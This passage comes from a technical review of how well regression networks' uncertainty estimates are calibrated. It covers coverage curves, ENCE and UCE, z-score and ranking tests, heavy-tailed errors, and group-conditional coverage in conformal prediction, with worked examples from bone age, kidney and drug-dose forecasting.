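| Predictions too low | 0.4% | 25.9% | 32.5% | 73.6% | 94.2% |
| Heavy tails | 4.4% | 4.4% | 57.6% | 91.3% | 97.9% |

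*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, gives the usual reading of the histograms. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall at the extremes and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. The U shape is visible even when the distributions are much less overconfident than those in the table. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) simulates forecasts with three-quarters of the right standard deviation. The lowest and highest tenths of these forecast distributions should each contain about 17% of outcomes instead of 10%.

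Bias makes the histogram slope. If predictions are too low, too many outcomes fall at the right-hand end and the quantile curve lies below the diagonal throughout. Bias is easy to mistake for overconfidence from the central-interval figures alone, because coverage is too low at all three levels. Widening the intervals would restore coverage, but shifting the predictions would do so without the extra width.

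Heavy tails are the easiest of these faults to misread. Compared with a normal distribution of the same standard deviation, a heavy-tailed one has more small errors and more very large ones, with fewer in between. In a histogram with ten bars, this looks like a network whose distributions are too wide, because the lowest tenth holds only about 8% of outcomes. But the lowest hundredth holds 1.5% of outcomes, and the network's 99% intervals miss twice as often as they should.

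### Failures that cancel

A central interval can have the right coverage even if both of its ends are wrong. Suppose the bone-age network predicts a standard deviation of 5.5 months, so that its 90% intervals extend 9 months on each side. Its errors have a standard deviation of only 4 months, but its predictions are 4 months too low on average. The intervals still cover almost exactly 90% of children, because the extra width offsets the bias. About 10% of bone ages lie above the upper end and almost none below the lower end.

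A doctor who only wants to know whether a child's bone age could be above 129 months would use the upper end of the interval, which bone age should exceed one time in twenty. Here bone age exceeds it one time in ten. The coverage test does not detect this error, but counting the misses on each side separately does. Among 200 children, we would expect about ten misses on each side, and this network would have about 20 above and none below. If misses were equally likely on either side, the chance of all 20 falling on the same side would be about two in a million.

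### The average gap

Papers often condense the calibration curve into one number. Dheur and Ben Taieb use the average absolute gap between the nominal levels and the observed shares:

(1/M) Σ |pⱼ − p̂ⱼ|,

where M is the number of levels. Kuleshov and colleagues add up the squared gaps, with optional weights, and Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, use the unweighted sum under the name coverage calibration error. Such a sum grows with the number of levels. A network that is off by 5 percentage points at every level scores 0.0225 with nine levels and 0.0475 with nineteen, while the average absolute gap is 0.05 in both cases. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, and none of them reveals whether the network was overconfident or underconfident.

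Sampling error gives even a perfectly calibrated model an average gap above zero. Over the nineteen levels from 5% to 95%, that gap would be about 1 percentage point with 1,000 independent cases, 2.3 points with 200 and 5.3 points with 38. In Kong's test of 38 lesions, four methods had average gaps of 7.1 to 11.3 points, so the better ones are not far from what perfect calibration would give. Pernot's test allows for sampling error by comparing the area between the curve and the diagonal with half the area of the curve's 95% confidence band.

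Dheur and Ben Taieb simulated the gap of a perfectly calibrated model for each of 57 datasets and compared it with the gap of a network that predicts a mixture of normal distributions. After correcting for the number of tests, they report that the network was significantly miscalibrated on 11 datasets. This seems inconsistent with their statement that most datasets had a p-value of zero, which would remain significant after any such correction, so the true count may be much higher. A non-significant result also does not show that the network was well calibrated, because a small test set can fail to reveal miscalibration. The smallest dataset had 135 cases, and only a tenth of them went into each test set.

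### A curve from a kidney disease forecaster

In *Eigen-guided transformer*, Saeed and Aldera (2026) trained a network on intensive care records to forecast creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. They produced intervals using Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes and published the coverage at five levels.

| Nominal level | Observed coverage | Average width (mg/dL) |
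|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.1% | 0.77 |
| 70% | 89.0% | 1.19 |
| 80% | 92.3% | 1.47 |
| 90% | 95.8% | 1.89 |
| 95% | 98.0% | 2.25 |

Saeed and Aldera's abstract describes "precisely calibrated prediction intervals with 95.8% observed coverage". It does not mention that the nominal level was 90%, and many readers will presumably assume 95%, which would make the result look nearly perfect. The body of the paper describes the excess coverage as "minor", but at the 50% level it is 30 percentage points. If the 697 test cases in their breakdown by sex are independent, correct 50% intervals would cover between about 46% and 54% of them.

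The excess coverage shrinks at higher levels mostly because coverage cannot go above 100%. At every level, the network's intervals missed about 40% as often as they should have. The 50% intervals missed 19.9% of outcomes instead of 50%, the 90% intervals 4.2% instead of 10%, and the 95% intervals 2.0% instead of 5%.

Saeed and Aldera argue that underconfidence is much better than overconfidence in clinical use. That is plausible, but underconfidence makes ranges wider than necessary. A doctor who asks this network for an 80% range would get one 1.47 mg/dL wide, although the range labelled 50% already has 80% coverage and is about half as wide.

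Dividing all the interval widths by a constant would not fix the coverage curve. If the errors were normal and the stated standard deviation were too large by a constant factor, 80.1% coverage at the 50% level would imply 99.8% coverage at the 90% level. The observed coverage there is only 95.8%, so large errors are more common, relative to small ones, than a normal distribution allows. The errors could be heavy-tailed in general, or creatinine could be easier to forecast for some patients than for others.

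### Why 95% is a special level

Many models output only a standard deviation for each prediction, not the shape of the error distribution. Testing coverage then requires assuming a shape, so a test can fail because that assumption is wrong even when the standard deviation is right. Pernot (2024) argues in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* that the assumption hardly matters at the 95% level.

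A z-score is a prediction error divided by its stated standard deviation. If the stated standard deviations are right and the predictions are unbiased, the z-scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but their distribution can still have heavy tails. Pernot found that Student's t distributions usually describe z-scores well. In a normal distribution, 95% of z-scores lie between −1.96 and 1.96. In a t distribution scaled to a variance of 1, that share stays within about half a percentage point of 95% if there are more than 3 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). One can therefore check whether about 95% of errors are smaller than 1.96 stated standard deviations without knowing how heavy the tails are.

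Pernot applied this test to 33 datasets of materials properties, with predictions from random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. The developers had already recalibrated the uncertainties. A dataset passed if the Wilson interval around its coverage overlapped the range from 94.5% to 95.5%. Eighteen datasets passed and 5 failed, with coverage that was slightly too high but never above 97%. Pernot judged the other 10 untestable because their z-scores had such heavy tails or extreme outliers that even the 95% level was not reliable. The usual alternative, checking whether the squared z-scores average 1, left 16 datasets untestable because a few huge errors can dominate an average of squares. In a coverage test, each of those errors counts as only one miss.

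At one standard deviation, coverage was above the expected level of about two-thirds on all 33 datasets, including the 18 that passed at 95%. Heavy tails produce this pattern. For a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, 74.7% of z-scores lie within 1 standard deviation of zero, compared with 68.3% for a normal distribution. Within 1.96 standard deviations the shares are 94.7% and 95.0%, and within 3 they are 98.8% and 99.7%. The heavy-tailed distribution has more of its probability near the centre and more far out, so its coverage is higher than the normal distribution's for narrow intervals and lower for wide ones, with the crossover close to 1.96 standard deviations.

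Passing the test at 95% is therefore evidence about the size of the stated standard deviations, but not about the shape of the distribution. Intervals at 50% or 99%, computed from the same standard deviations with the normal formula, could still be badly off. The kidney forecaster's 98.0% coverage at the 95% level suggests that its standard deviations are also too large, unless its tails are even heavier than Pernot's test allows.

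## Comparing errors with stated uncertainties

A network can have the right coverage at every level even if its stated uncertainties are unrelated to its errors. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, raised this objection to the definition of calibration that Kuleshov and colleagues use.

Suppose a network's bone-age errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 months for every child, and a coin toss decides how wide each interval is. The 90% interval extends 7.7 months on each side of the prediction after heads and 30.8 months after tails. The narrow intervals cover 80% of the children who get them and the wide ones cover practically all, so overall coverage is 90%. The 50% intervals extend 1.8 months after heads and 7.1 months after tails, covering 23% and 77% of children, for an average of 50%.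 The network can get every level right by scaling one fixed distribution by a factor of 3 after heads and 12 after tails. That distribution must match the distribution of the errors after each is divided by its factor, which here is an equal mix of two normal distributions with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

Levi and colleagues give an example in which the outcome y and an independent number z are both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The forecast for y is a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with extremely heavy tails) centred on zero with scale |z|. Half of a Cauchy distribution lies within one scale unit of its centre, so the 50% interval runs from −|z| to |z|. It contains y whenever y is closer to zero than z is, which happens half the time by symmetry. Intervals at other levels also have the correct coverage, because the ratio of two independent standard normal numbers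 follows a Cauchy distribution.

They also tried this on a network trained to predict outcomes in simulated data. They generated 50,000 cases, gave each of the network's predictions a random standard deviation between 1 and 10, and recalibrated the standard deviations with Kuleshov and colleagues' method on 6,000 held-out cases. The calibration curve then followed the diagonal almost exactly, even though the stated uncertainties were still unrelated to the noise in the data.

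Checking sharpness as well would help a little. The coin-toss network's 90% intervals are 38 months wide on average, about twice the 20 months that would be enough for 90% coverage if every child's interval had the same width. But Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, points out that sharpness has no target value. Comparing sharpness can help someone choose between two networks, but someone testing only the coin-toss network would not know that 38 months is too wide.

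### Matching squared errors to variances

Levi and colleagues propose a different definition. Among all cases with the same stated variance v, the mean squared error should be v:

E[(y − μ(x))² | σ²(x) = v] = v for every v.

If a network predicts a standard deviation of 5 months for a group of children, its mean squared error for that group should be 25. The coin-toss network fails this test. It predicts a standard deviation of 4.4 months for one group and 17.5 months for the other, but its errors have a standard deviation of 6 months in both.

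Two cases rarely have the same stated variance, so the test groups similar cases into bins. Levi and colleagues sort the test cases by stated standard deviation and divide them into N bins with equal numbers of cases. For each bin they compute the root mean variance (RMV), the square root of the average stated variance, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). A reliability diagram plots RMSE against RMV. Errors are as large as stated for points on the diagonal, and the network is overconfident for points above it.

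They applied this to a network that locates cars, people and other objects in photographs of road scenes, using about 37,000 objects. The network predicted the position, width and height of a box around each object, with a standard deviation for each number. Larger stated uncertainties went with larger errors, as all the curves rose. However, the curves lay entirely above the diagonal.

The expected normalized calibration error, ENCE, condenses the diagram into one number:

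ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

For the road scenes it was between 12.6% and 25.4%. Laves and colleagues use the uncertainty calibration error, UCE, which compares variances and does not divide by the stated value:

UCE = Σ (nⱼ/n) |MSE(j) − MV(j)|.

Here nⱼ is the number of cases in bin j, n is the total, MSE is the mean squared error and MV is the mean stated variance. The bins span equal ranges of uncertainty and can hold very different numbers of cases, so the formula weights them.

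Suppose a test of bone-age predictions has three bins with equal numbers of children:

| Stated error, RMV (months) | Observed error, RMSE (months) | Relative gap | Variance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

ENCE is the average relative gap, 0.25, and UCE is the average variance gap, 4.7 square months. The first two bins are both off by one month, but ENCE gives twice as much weight to the first and UCE gives almost twice as much to the second. If the observed error in the third bin were 9 months instead of 8, its variance gap would be 17 square months. UCE would more than double, to 10.3, while ENCE would rise only to 0.29. UCE mostly reflects the cases with large stated uncertainties, while ENCE mostly reflects those with small ones, which doctors probably double-check least. ENCE also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.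 It is 1 when the standard deviations are half the right size and 0.5 when they are twice the right size.

UCE is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the outcome. Laves and colleagues rescaled all outcomes to lie between 0 and 1. Before recalibration, their three bone-age networks with dropout had UCEs of 0.28%, 0.31% and 0.30%, which are large relative to the networks' mean squared errors of 0.53%, 0.35% and 0.35% on the same scale. The UCEs were almost the same even though the networks were overconfident to very different degrees. To match the errors on held-out cases, the group had to multiply the networks' standard deviations by 1.4, 2.5 and 4.0.

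Even papers that report ENCE do not all use the same formula. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), a benchmark that favours ENCE, uses Levi and colleagues' version. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compares variances instead of their square roots, which would change the example's result from 0.25 to 0.60.

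### Perfect scores for a constant

A network can have an ENCE of zero if it outputs its overall root-mean-square error as the standard deviation for every child. This is correct if errors are equally large for everyone, but otherwise it does not help a doctor tell a reliable estimate from an unreliable one. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations, which is the standard deviation of those values divided by their mean. It is zero when every stated standard deviation is the same, and it was between 0.26 and 0.40 for the road scenes.

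Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019) warn in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* that more variation in stated uncertainties is not necessarily better. The right amount depends on the dataset, and random uncertainties can vary widely. The coin-toss network has a coefficient of variation of 0.60, higher than any for the road scenes.

Combining ENCE and the coefficient of variation into one score is therefore risky. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) defines such a score as the logarithm of the sum of ENCE and the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation, where lower is better. A network with an ENCE of zero and a coefficient of variation of 0.4 would score 0.92. The coin-toss network would get a better score, 0.78, despite its ENCE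 of 0.51.

### Squared z-scores

One test that needs no bins is whether the squared z-scores average 1 over the whole test set. An average of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as stated. Another test compares the mean squared error of all cases with their mean stated variance, but it ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error.

Pernot demonstrates the difference with 5,000 simulated cases whose noise varied widely. With the correct uncertainties, the variance of the errors was 0.98 times the mean stated variance, and the variance of the z-scores was 1.02. Pernot then shuffled the uncertainties among the cases. The ratio stayed at 0.98, since shuffling changes neither the variance of the errors nor the mean stated variance, but the variance of the z-scores rose to 53.8 because some large errors now had very small stated standard deviations.

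The z-score test also misses some bad uncertainties. The coin-toss network's squared z-scores average exactly 1, because the excess after heads makes up for the shortfall after tails. Comparing the variances reveals the problem, since the mean stated variance is 163 and the mean squared error is 36. Running both tests is therefore better than running one, but some useless uncertainties pass both. In another of Pernot's simulations, the stated uncertainties varied at random by about 10% around a constant and had no connection with the errors. The two tests still gave 0.97 and 1.02, both close to the ideal value of 1.

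### Ranking tests

Ranking tests check only whether larger stated uncertainties go with larger errors. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of cases by stated uncertainty agrees with their order by error size. Sparsification removes the most uncertain cases first and recomputes the error of the rest. If the uncertainties are informative, the error falls as more cases are removed.

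Suppose a network's errors have a standard deviation of 2 months for half the children and 8 months for the other half. The overall root-mean-square error is then 5.8 months. The table compares four sets of stated standard deviations for the same predictions.

| Stated standard deviations | Root mean variance (months) | Mean squared z-score | ENCE | Error after removing the most uncertain half (months) |
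|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for each child | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Right values, shuffled among the children | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Right values, all halved | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5.8 months for everyone | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.8 (a random half) |

Halving every standard deviation does not change how the children rank by uncertainty, so the rank correlation and the sparsification result stay the same. But the 90% intervals now cover only 59% of outcomes, and a ranking test cannot detect this overconfidence. Unlike ENCE, however, a ranking test does detect that a constant standard deviation is uninformative.

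Scalia and colleagues found good ranking with bad calibration when they used an ensemble of 15 networks to predict the formation enthalpy of organic molecules, a measure of the energy needed to form them. The average predicted variance ranked the errors nearly as well as the disagreement between the networks did, but it was much too small, and its ENCE was 4.5 times that of the disagreement. The study also compared ensembles, dropout, and networks trained on random resamples of the data. Coverage and ENCE put these three methods in the same order, so Levi and colleagues' objection does not mean that coverage is usually misleading when networks have learned their uncertainties from data.

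A rank correlation also has no natural target. It cannot be 1, because a large stated uncertainty allows small errors as well as large ones. In the example, even with the right standard deviations, a child from the 2-month group has a larger error than a child from the 8-month group 16% of the time. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) puts the correlation for valid uncertainties at around 0.5.

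Sparsification has a similar problem. Researchers often compare its curve with an "oracle" curve, made by removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. Because different networks make different errors, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) recommends comparing networks by each one's distance from its own oracle. Pernot objects that matching the oracle would require knowing the size of every error in advance. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so halving all the stated uncertainties doesn't change it.

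Pernot replaces the oracle with a reference curve from simulated errors. Each simulation draws a random error for every case from a distribution with the stated standard deviation and repeats the sparsification with these errors. Many repetitions give an average curve and a 95% band around it. If the stated uncertainties are too small, the real curve lies above the reference. Pernot tested this on Diffusion, a materials dataset with 2,040 cases whose stated uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. The total distance between the real and reference curves was 9.5, while chance would rarely produce more than 1.1. Dividing every uncertainty by √2, which would not have changed the oracle, reduced the distance to 0.77, within the limit of 0.83 for the new values.

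### How many bins

ENCE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network, and it depends on how many bins the researcher chooses. With k cases in a bin and normally distributed errors, the observed root-mean-square error differs from the true one by a fraction of about 1/√(πk) on average. ENCE averages absolute gaps, so chance deviations in opposite directions do not cancel. For M test cases in N bins, perfect calibration therefore gives

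ENCE ≈ √(N/(πM)).

With 5,000 cases in 36 bins, chance alone contributes about 5% to the ENCE, which matches a simulation by Pernot (2023) in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*. With 200 children in 10 bins, it contributes 13%, as much as the lowest of Levi and colleagues' scores for the road scenes. Their scores still indicate overconfidence, because chance would contribute only about 1% with 37,000 objects in 15 bins.

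The number of bins matters less for a badly calibrated network. If every stated standard deviation is 20% too small, the gap has the same sign in every bin, and ENCE stays near 25% unless the bins become very small. The number of bins matters more when scores are low or when comparing studies that use different numbers of bins. Bench and colleagues used 15 bins for every method, so their relative gaps for blood pressure, which are ENCE values, are at least comparable with each other.

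As a remedy, Pernot computes ENCE for many different numbers of bins, plots it against √N, and extends a straight line back to N = 0. The intercept estimates the calibration error without the contribution from chance. For 13,885 molecules from the QM9 collection, the original researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and called it low. Pernot's intercept was 1.9%, which is lower but still significantly above zero. For the Diffusion dataset and one on perovskites, a class of crystals, ENCE was roughly 30% and 25% before recalibration, and the intercepts afterward were 6% and 7%. The method is somewhat rough, since the line for Diffusion is fitted to only six points, and all the points reuse the same cases, so the confidence interval for the intercept is probably too narrow.

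*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) examines another option, which is to simulate errors from the stated uncertainties and compute their ENCE. This gives a target value for the score, but the target depends on the shape assumed for the error distribution, which is usually unknown. Pernot suggests trying both a normal distribution and a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, and not using the score to validate a network if the two targets differ by more than their statistical uncertainty. ENCE and the correlation between errors and uncertainties both turned out to be too sensitive to the choice of distribution. The mean squared z-score needs no simulation because its target is always 1.

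*V-ECE* (2026) notes that noise also inflates the binned calibration error of classifiers, and proposes an estimate on held-out data that tends to understate miscalibration instead. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a binned score becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

Using very few bins can also hide problems. In one set of perovskite predictions, Pernot found a cluster of errors smaller than 0.00000001 with stated uncertainties of about 0.01. Neither a reliability diagram with 15 bins nor a z-score analysis with 20 revealed it. It showed up with 30 bins, and also in the sparsification curve, which needs no bins and dropped abruptly to zero. The most uncertain cases are often few and far apart, and Scalia and colleagues could not tell whether the deviations among them came from bad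 uncertainties or from too little data.

### Heavy tails

Extreme cases can distort every measure based on squared errors, not only the mean squared z-score. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) applied two tests to nine datasets of chemical and physical properties whose uncertainties other researchers had already recalibrated. One test checked whether the squared z-scores average 1, and the other whether the root-mean-square error equals the root mean variance. Correct uncertainties should pass both, but the tests disagreed on five of the nine datasets and on 19 of a further 33.

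In one of the perovskite datasets, the two tests gave opposite results. The mean squared z-score was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.30, which means that the network was overconfident. But the root mean variance would have to shrink by 5.5% to match the errors, which suggests slight underconfidence if anything. A few very large stated uncertainties can cause this, because they raise the mean variance a lot but add only a few z-scores close to zero. When Pernot removed the 5% of cases with the largest uncertainties, the tests agreed notably better on three of the five datasets where they had disagreed.

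Heavy-tailed errors are harder to deal with because they affect both tests. Pernot simulated perfectly calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases, which a test at the 95% level should accept 95% of the time. With heavy-tailed uncertainties and normal errors, the z-score test did so, but the comparison of variances accepted fewer than 80% in the worst case. When the errors divided by their stated uncertainties followed a t distribution, both tests became unreliable below 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 they accepted only about 65%. The tests fail because their confidence intervals come from resampling the data, and a sample often contains too few extreme errors to show how much the average could vary.

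Outliers can also make a calibration test pass a dataset it should reject. In a dataset of 5,905 elastic properties, five outlying errors pushed the mean squared z-score to about 820, but the dataset passed because the same outliers made the confidence interval enormous. To catch such cases, Pernot measures the skewness of the squared errors, uncertainties and z-scores with a statistic that outliers hardly affect, and treats the calibration tests as unreliable when the skewness exceeds certain limits. Sorting the cases into bins by stated uncertainty separates the extreme uncertainties from the rest, but extreme errors can still fall into any bin, so ENCE and UCE remain vulnerable.

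Pernot suggests three remedies. Developers can add the cases with the largest errors and uncertainties to the training data, and repeat this until the tails shrink. They can give up formal tests and judge calibration from graphs. Or they can replace standard deviations with prediction intervals and test their coverage, which Pernot considers the most promising.

Counting misses can also answer Levi and colleagues' objection if researchers count them separately at different levels of stated uncertainty. Pernot took the 18 materials datasets that passed the coverage test at the 95% level, divided each into 20 bins by stated uncertainty, and measured coverage in every bin. Most datasets had roughly even coverage across bins. In the worst one, 4 of the 20 bins failed, and uncertainties between 0.2 and 0.3 were consistently too small. The same check would detect the coin-toss network's miscalibration,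 because its narrow 90% intervals cover 80% of outcomes and its wide ones cover practically all of them.

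## When correct average coverage hides failures for some patients

Suppose a network predicts the weekly dose of a drug. Its errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 mg for half the patients and 10 mg for the other half. If every interval extends 12.8 mg on each side of the prediction, it contains the right dose for practically all of the first group but only 80% of the second. Overall coverage matches the stated 90%, but nearly all the misses are among the patients whose doses are hardest to predict.

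The table compares these intervals with two alternatives that also cover 90% of patients overall.

| Intervals | Half-width, easy patients (mg) | Half-width, hard patients (mg) | Average half-width (mg) | Coverage, easy patients | Coverage, hard patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for everyone | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 100% | 80% |
| 90% coverage in each half | 3.3 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 90% | 90% |
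| Narrowest on average | 4.5 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 97.5% | 82.5% |

Adapting the widths so that each half gets 90% coverage makes the intervals 23% narrower on average. But the narrowest intervals that cover 90% of patients overall again cover less than 90% of the hard patients. An extra milligram of width captures more easy patients than hard ones, because the hard patients' doses are more spread out. A researcher who looks only for the narrowest intervals with the right overall coverage will therefore tend to cover too few of the patients with the largest errors.

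*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives a more extreme example, in which the input and the outcome are independent standard normal variables. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. The 3% of cases with inputs more than 2.15 from zero get no interval, so their coverage is zero. An interval of ±1.645 would cover 90% of outcomes for every input.

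### Coverage on average, by group and for each patient

Let X be everything the network receives about a patient, Y the outcome and C(X) the interval. For a nominal level of 90%, there are three versions of the claim that the intervals are wide enough:

- Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9.
- Group-conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 0.9 for every group G on a list.
- Fully conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for almost every x.

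*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who tells a patient to expect a 10 to 15 mmHg fall in blood pressure, based on the patient's age, family history and symptoms. If such predictions have 95% marginal coverage, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as these patients make up no more than 5% of the total. Fully conditional coverage rules this out because it requires 95% coverage for each combination of age, family history and symptoms.

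Overcoverage of one group does not make up for undercoverage of another. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) describes a method with a stated error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the 5% figure.

### Why no method can promise it for every patient

Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out cases, guarantees marginal coverage for any data distribution, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. No method can offer a similarly general and useful guarantee of fully conditional coverage. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method with guaranteed 90% conditional coverage under every distribution must usually give infinitely long intervals. In Vovk's version, the interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time for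 almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

The proof compares two patient populations that differ only in a very rare subset. Suppose a method has 10,000 training cases and often gives short intervals for a certain kind of patient. The subset lies within this kind and contains only one patient in ten million, so the chance that the training data include anyone from it is about 0.1%. In the second population, outcomes in this subset scatter over an enormous range. The training data will almost always look the same for both populations, so the method will give the same short intervals, which nearly always miss for the subset in the second population. To keep its guarantee there, the method can give short intervals at most 10% of the time, even in the first population. The argument applies to intervals of any finite length, because the outcomes in the second population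 can scatter as widely as necessary.

The theorem applies only to inputs that do not recur, such as X-rays, no two of which are identical. If the network received only a child's sex, one could collect enough boys and girls to set an interval width for each. The theorem also considers every possible distribution, including ones in which outcomes change abruptly between nearly identical patients. If similar patients are assumed to have similar outcome distributions, Lei and Wasserman's method achieves coverage that approaches the nominal level for every patient as the data grow. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the result depends on it and does not guarantee coverage for every patient with any finite sample.

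Barber and colleagues asked whether ignoring very small groups would help. Suppose we require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to use intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage. These miss 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, they miss only 5% of that tenth. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can meet the requirement with intervals that are substantially narrower on average. If errors follow the same normal distribution for everyone, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. If errors instead follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, they are 86% wider.

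The intervals must be so wide because "every group" includes arbitrary ones. In a population of a million patients, no two with identical data, any list of 100,000 is a group, including the 100,000 whose outcomes turn out to be furthest from the predictions. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold for this group too, because no one can tell such a population from a continuous one using a training set of ordinary size. The intervals must therefore cover 95% of the worst tenth, so they can miss at most 0.5% of all patients. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome for a given input.

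### Guarantees for groups named in advance

If researchers name the groups beforehand and the groups do not overlap, they can set the interval widths separately for each one, and Vovk proves that this guarantees coverage within every group. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) recommends this method for groups defined by attributes such as race or sex. Researchers can still train a single model on everyone's data and adjust only the interval widths by group. With m calibration cases in a group, expected coverage is at least the nominal level and, barring ties, at most 1/(m + 1) above it. A 90% interval requires at least nine calibration cases in each group, because with fewer the method returns an infinitely wide interval.

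Groups with larger errors get wider intervals. Romano and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since the width shows how uncertain the model's predictions are for a group and may prompt someone to collect more data. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, and finds that the two standards generally conflict. For example, suppose intervals contain high doses less often than low ones, at the same rates in both groups. The group with a larger share of patients who need high doses will then have lower overall coverage.

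Patients usually belong to several groups at once, such as women, people over 65 and people with kidney disease. Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest interval that any of the patient's groups requires, which is safe but can make intervals much wider than necessary. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a basic margin plus an adjustment for each group. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes this as an extension of quantile regression, because the method finds the adjustments by minimizing the pinball loss. In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups, *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) found that ordinary conformal intervals covered too few outcomes in high-variance groups and too many in low-variance ones. The group adjustments brought coverage close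 to the target in all 20 groups, with about the same average width.

With many groups and few calibration cases, the adjustments can overfit. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, show that simple quantile regression on group membership can then fall far short of the target. Their own method guarantees that coverage in each listed group G lies between

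1 − α and 1 − α + K / ((n + 1) P(X ∈ G)),

where 1 − α is the nominal level, K the number of groups and n the number of calibration cases. With 10 groups and 999 calibration cases, coverage can be at most 2 percentage points too high in a group that contains half the population. For a group of 5%, the formula allows 20 points, so the upper limit is above 100% and rules out nothing. The lower limit still holds, but the intervals may be much too wide. (A randomized version achieves exact coverage.)

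Gibbs and colleagues tested a more flexible version of their method by predicting violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. They required correct coverage when communities are weighted by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. The method achieved this, while ordinary conformal prediction did not. They had not required exact coverage for communities with older populations, where coverage was still too low, or for those with high median incomes, where it was too high.

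### Consistency and adaptivity

Sorting cases by stated uncertainty, as a reliability diagram does, will not necessarily reveal which patients have bad intervals. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the word consistency for what such a diagram tests, and adaptivity for calibration at each value of the input features. Adaptivity requires the squared z-scores to average 1 for every input:

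E[z² | X = x] = 1 for every x.

If the dose network outputs its overall root-mean-square error, 7.2 mg, as the uncertainty for every patient, it is perfectly consistent, but the mean squared z-score is 0.08 for the easy patients and 1.92 for the hard ones. When a network's stated uncertainties vary, the same averaging can hide errors inside every bin. For example, a bin labelled "5 mg" may combine patients with typical errors of 2 mg and of 7 mg.

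Conversely, a network can pass any test of adaptivity but fail the test of consistency. One example is the earlier network that sets its interval widths by tossing a coin. The coin toss is unrelated to the patient, so the mean squared z-score is 1 at every age and for both sexes.

Pernot tested both properties on 13,885 molecules from the QM9 collection. The mean squared z-score was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1, so calibration was good on average. Pernot then divided the molecules into 100 bins and counted the bins in which the 95% confidence interval for the mean squared z-score contained 1. About 95 should pass if the uncertainties are calibrated in every bin. When the molecules were binned by stated uncertainty, 86 bins passed, but only 60 passed when they were binned by molecular mass and 62 when they were binned by the fraction of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. The stated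 uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large for lighter molecules and slightly too small for heavier ones, so most of the failure was underconfidence.

Such tests need a lot of data. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin, and about 1,000 if the z-scores have heavy tails. The tests also require choosing features to group cases by, which is difficult for images. Researchers can use simple descriptors, as Pernot did with molecular mass, or let an algorithm group similar images. Random groups are a poor substitute because they rarely isolate the problem cases.

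### Searching for groups nobody named

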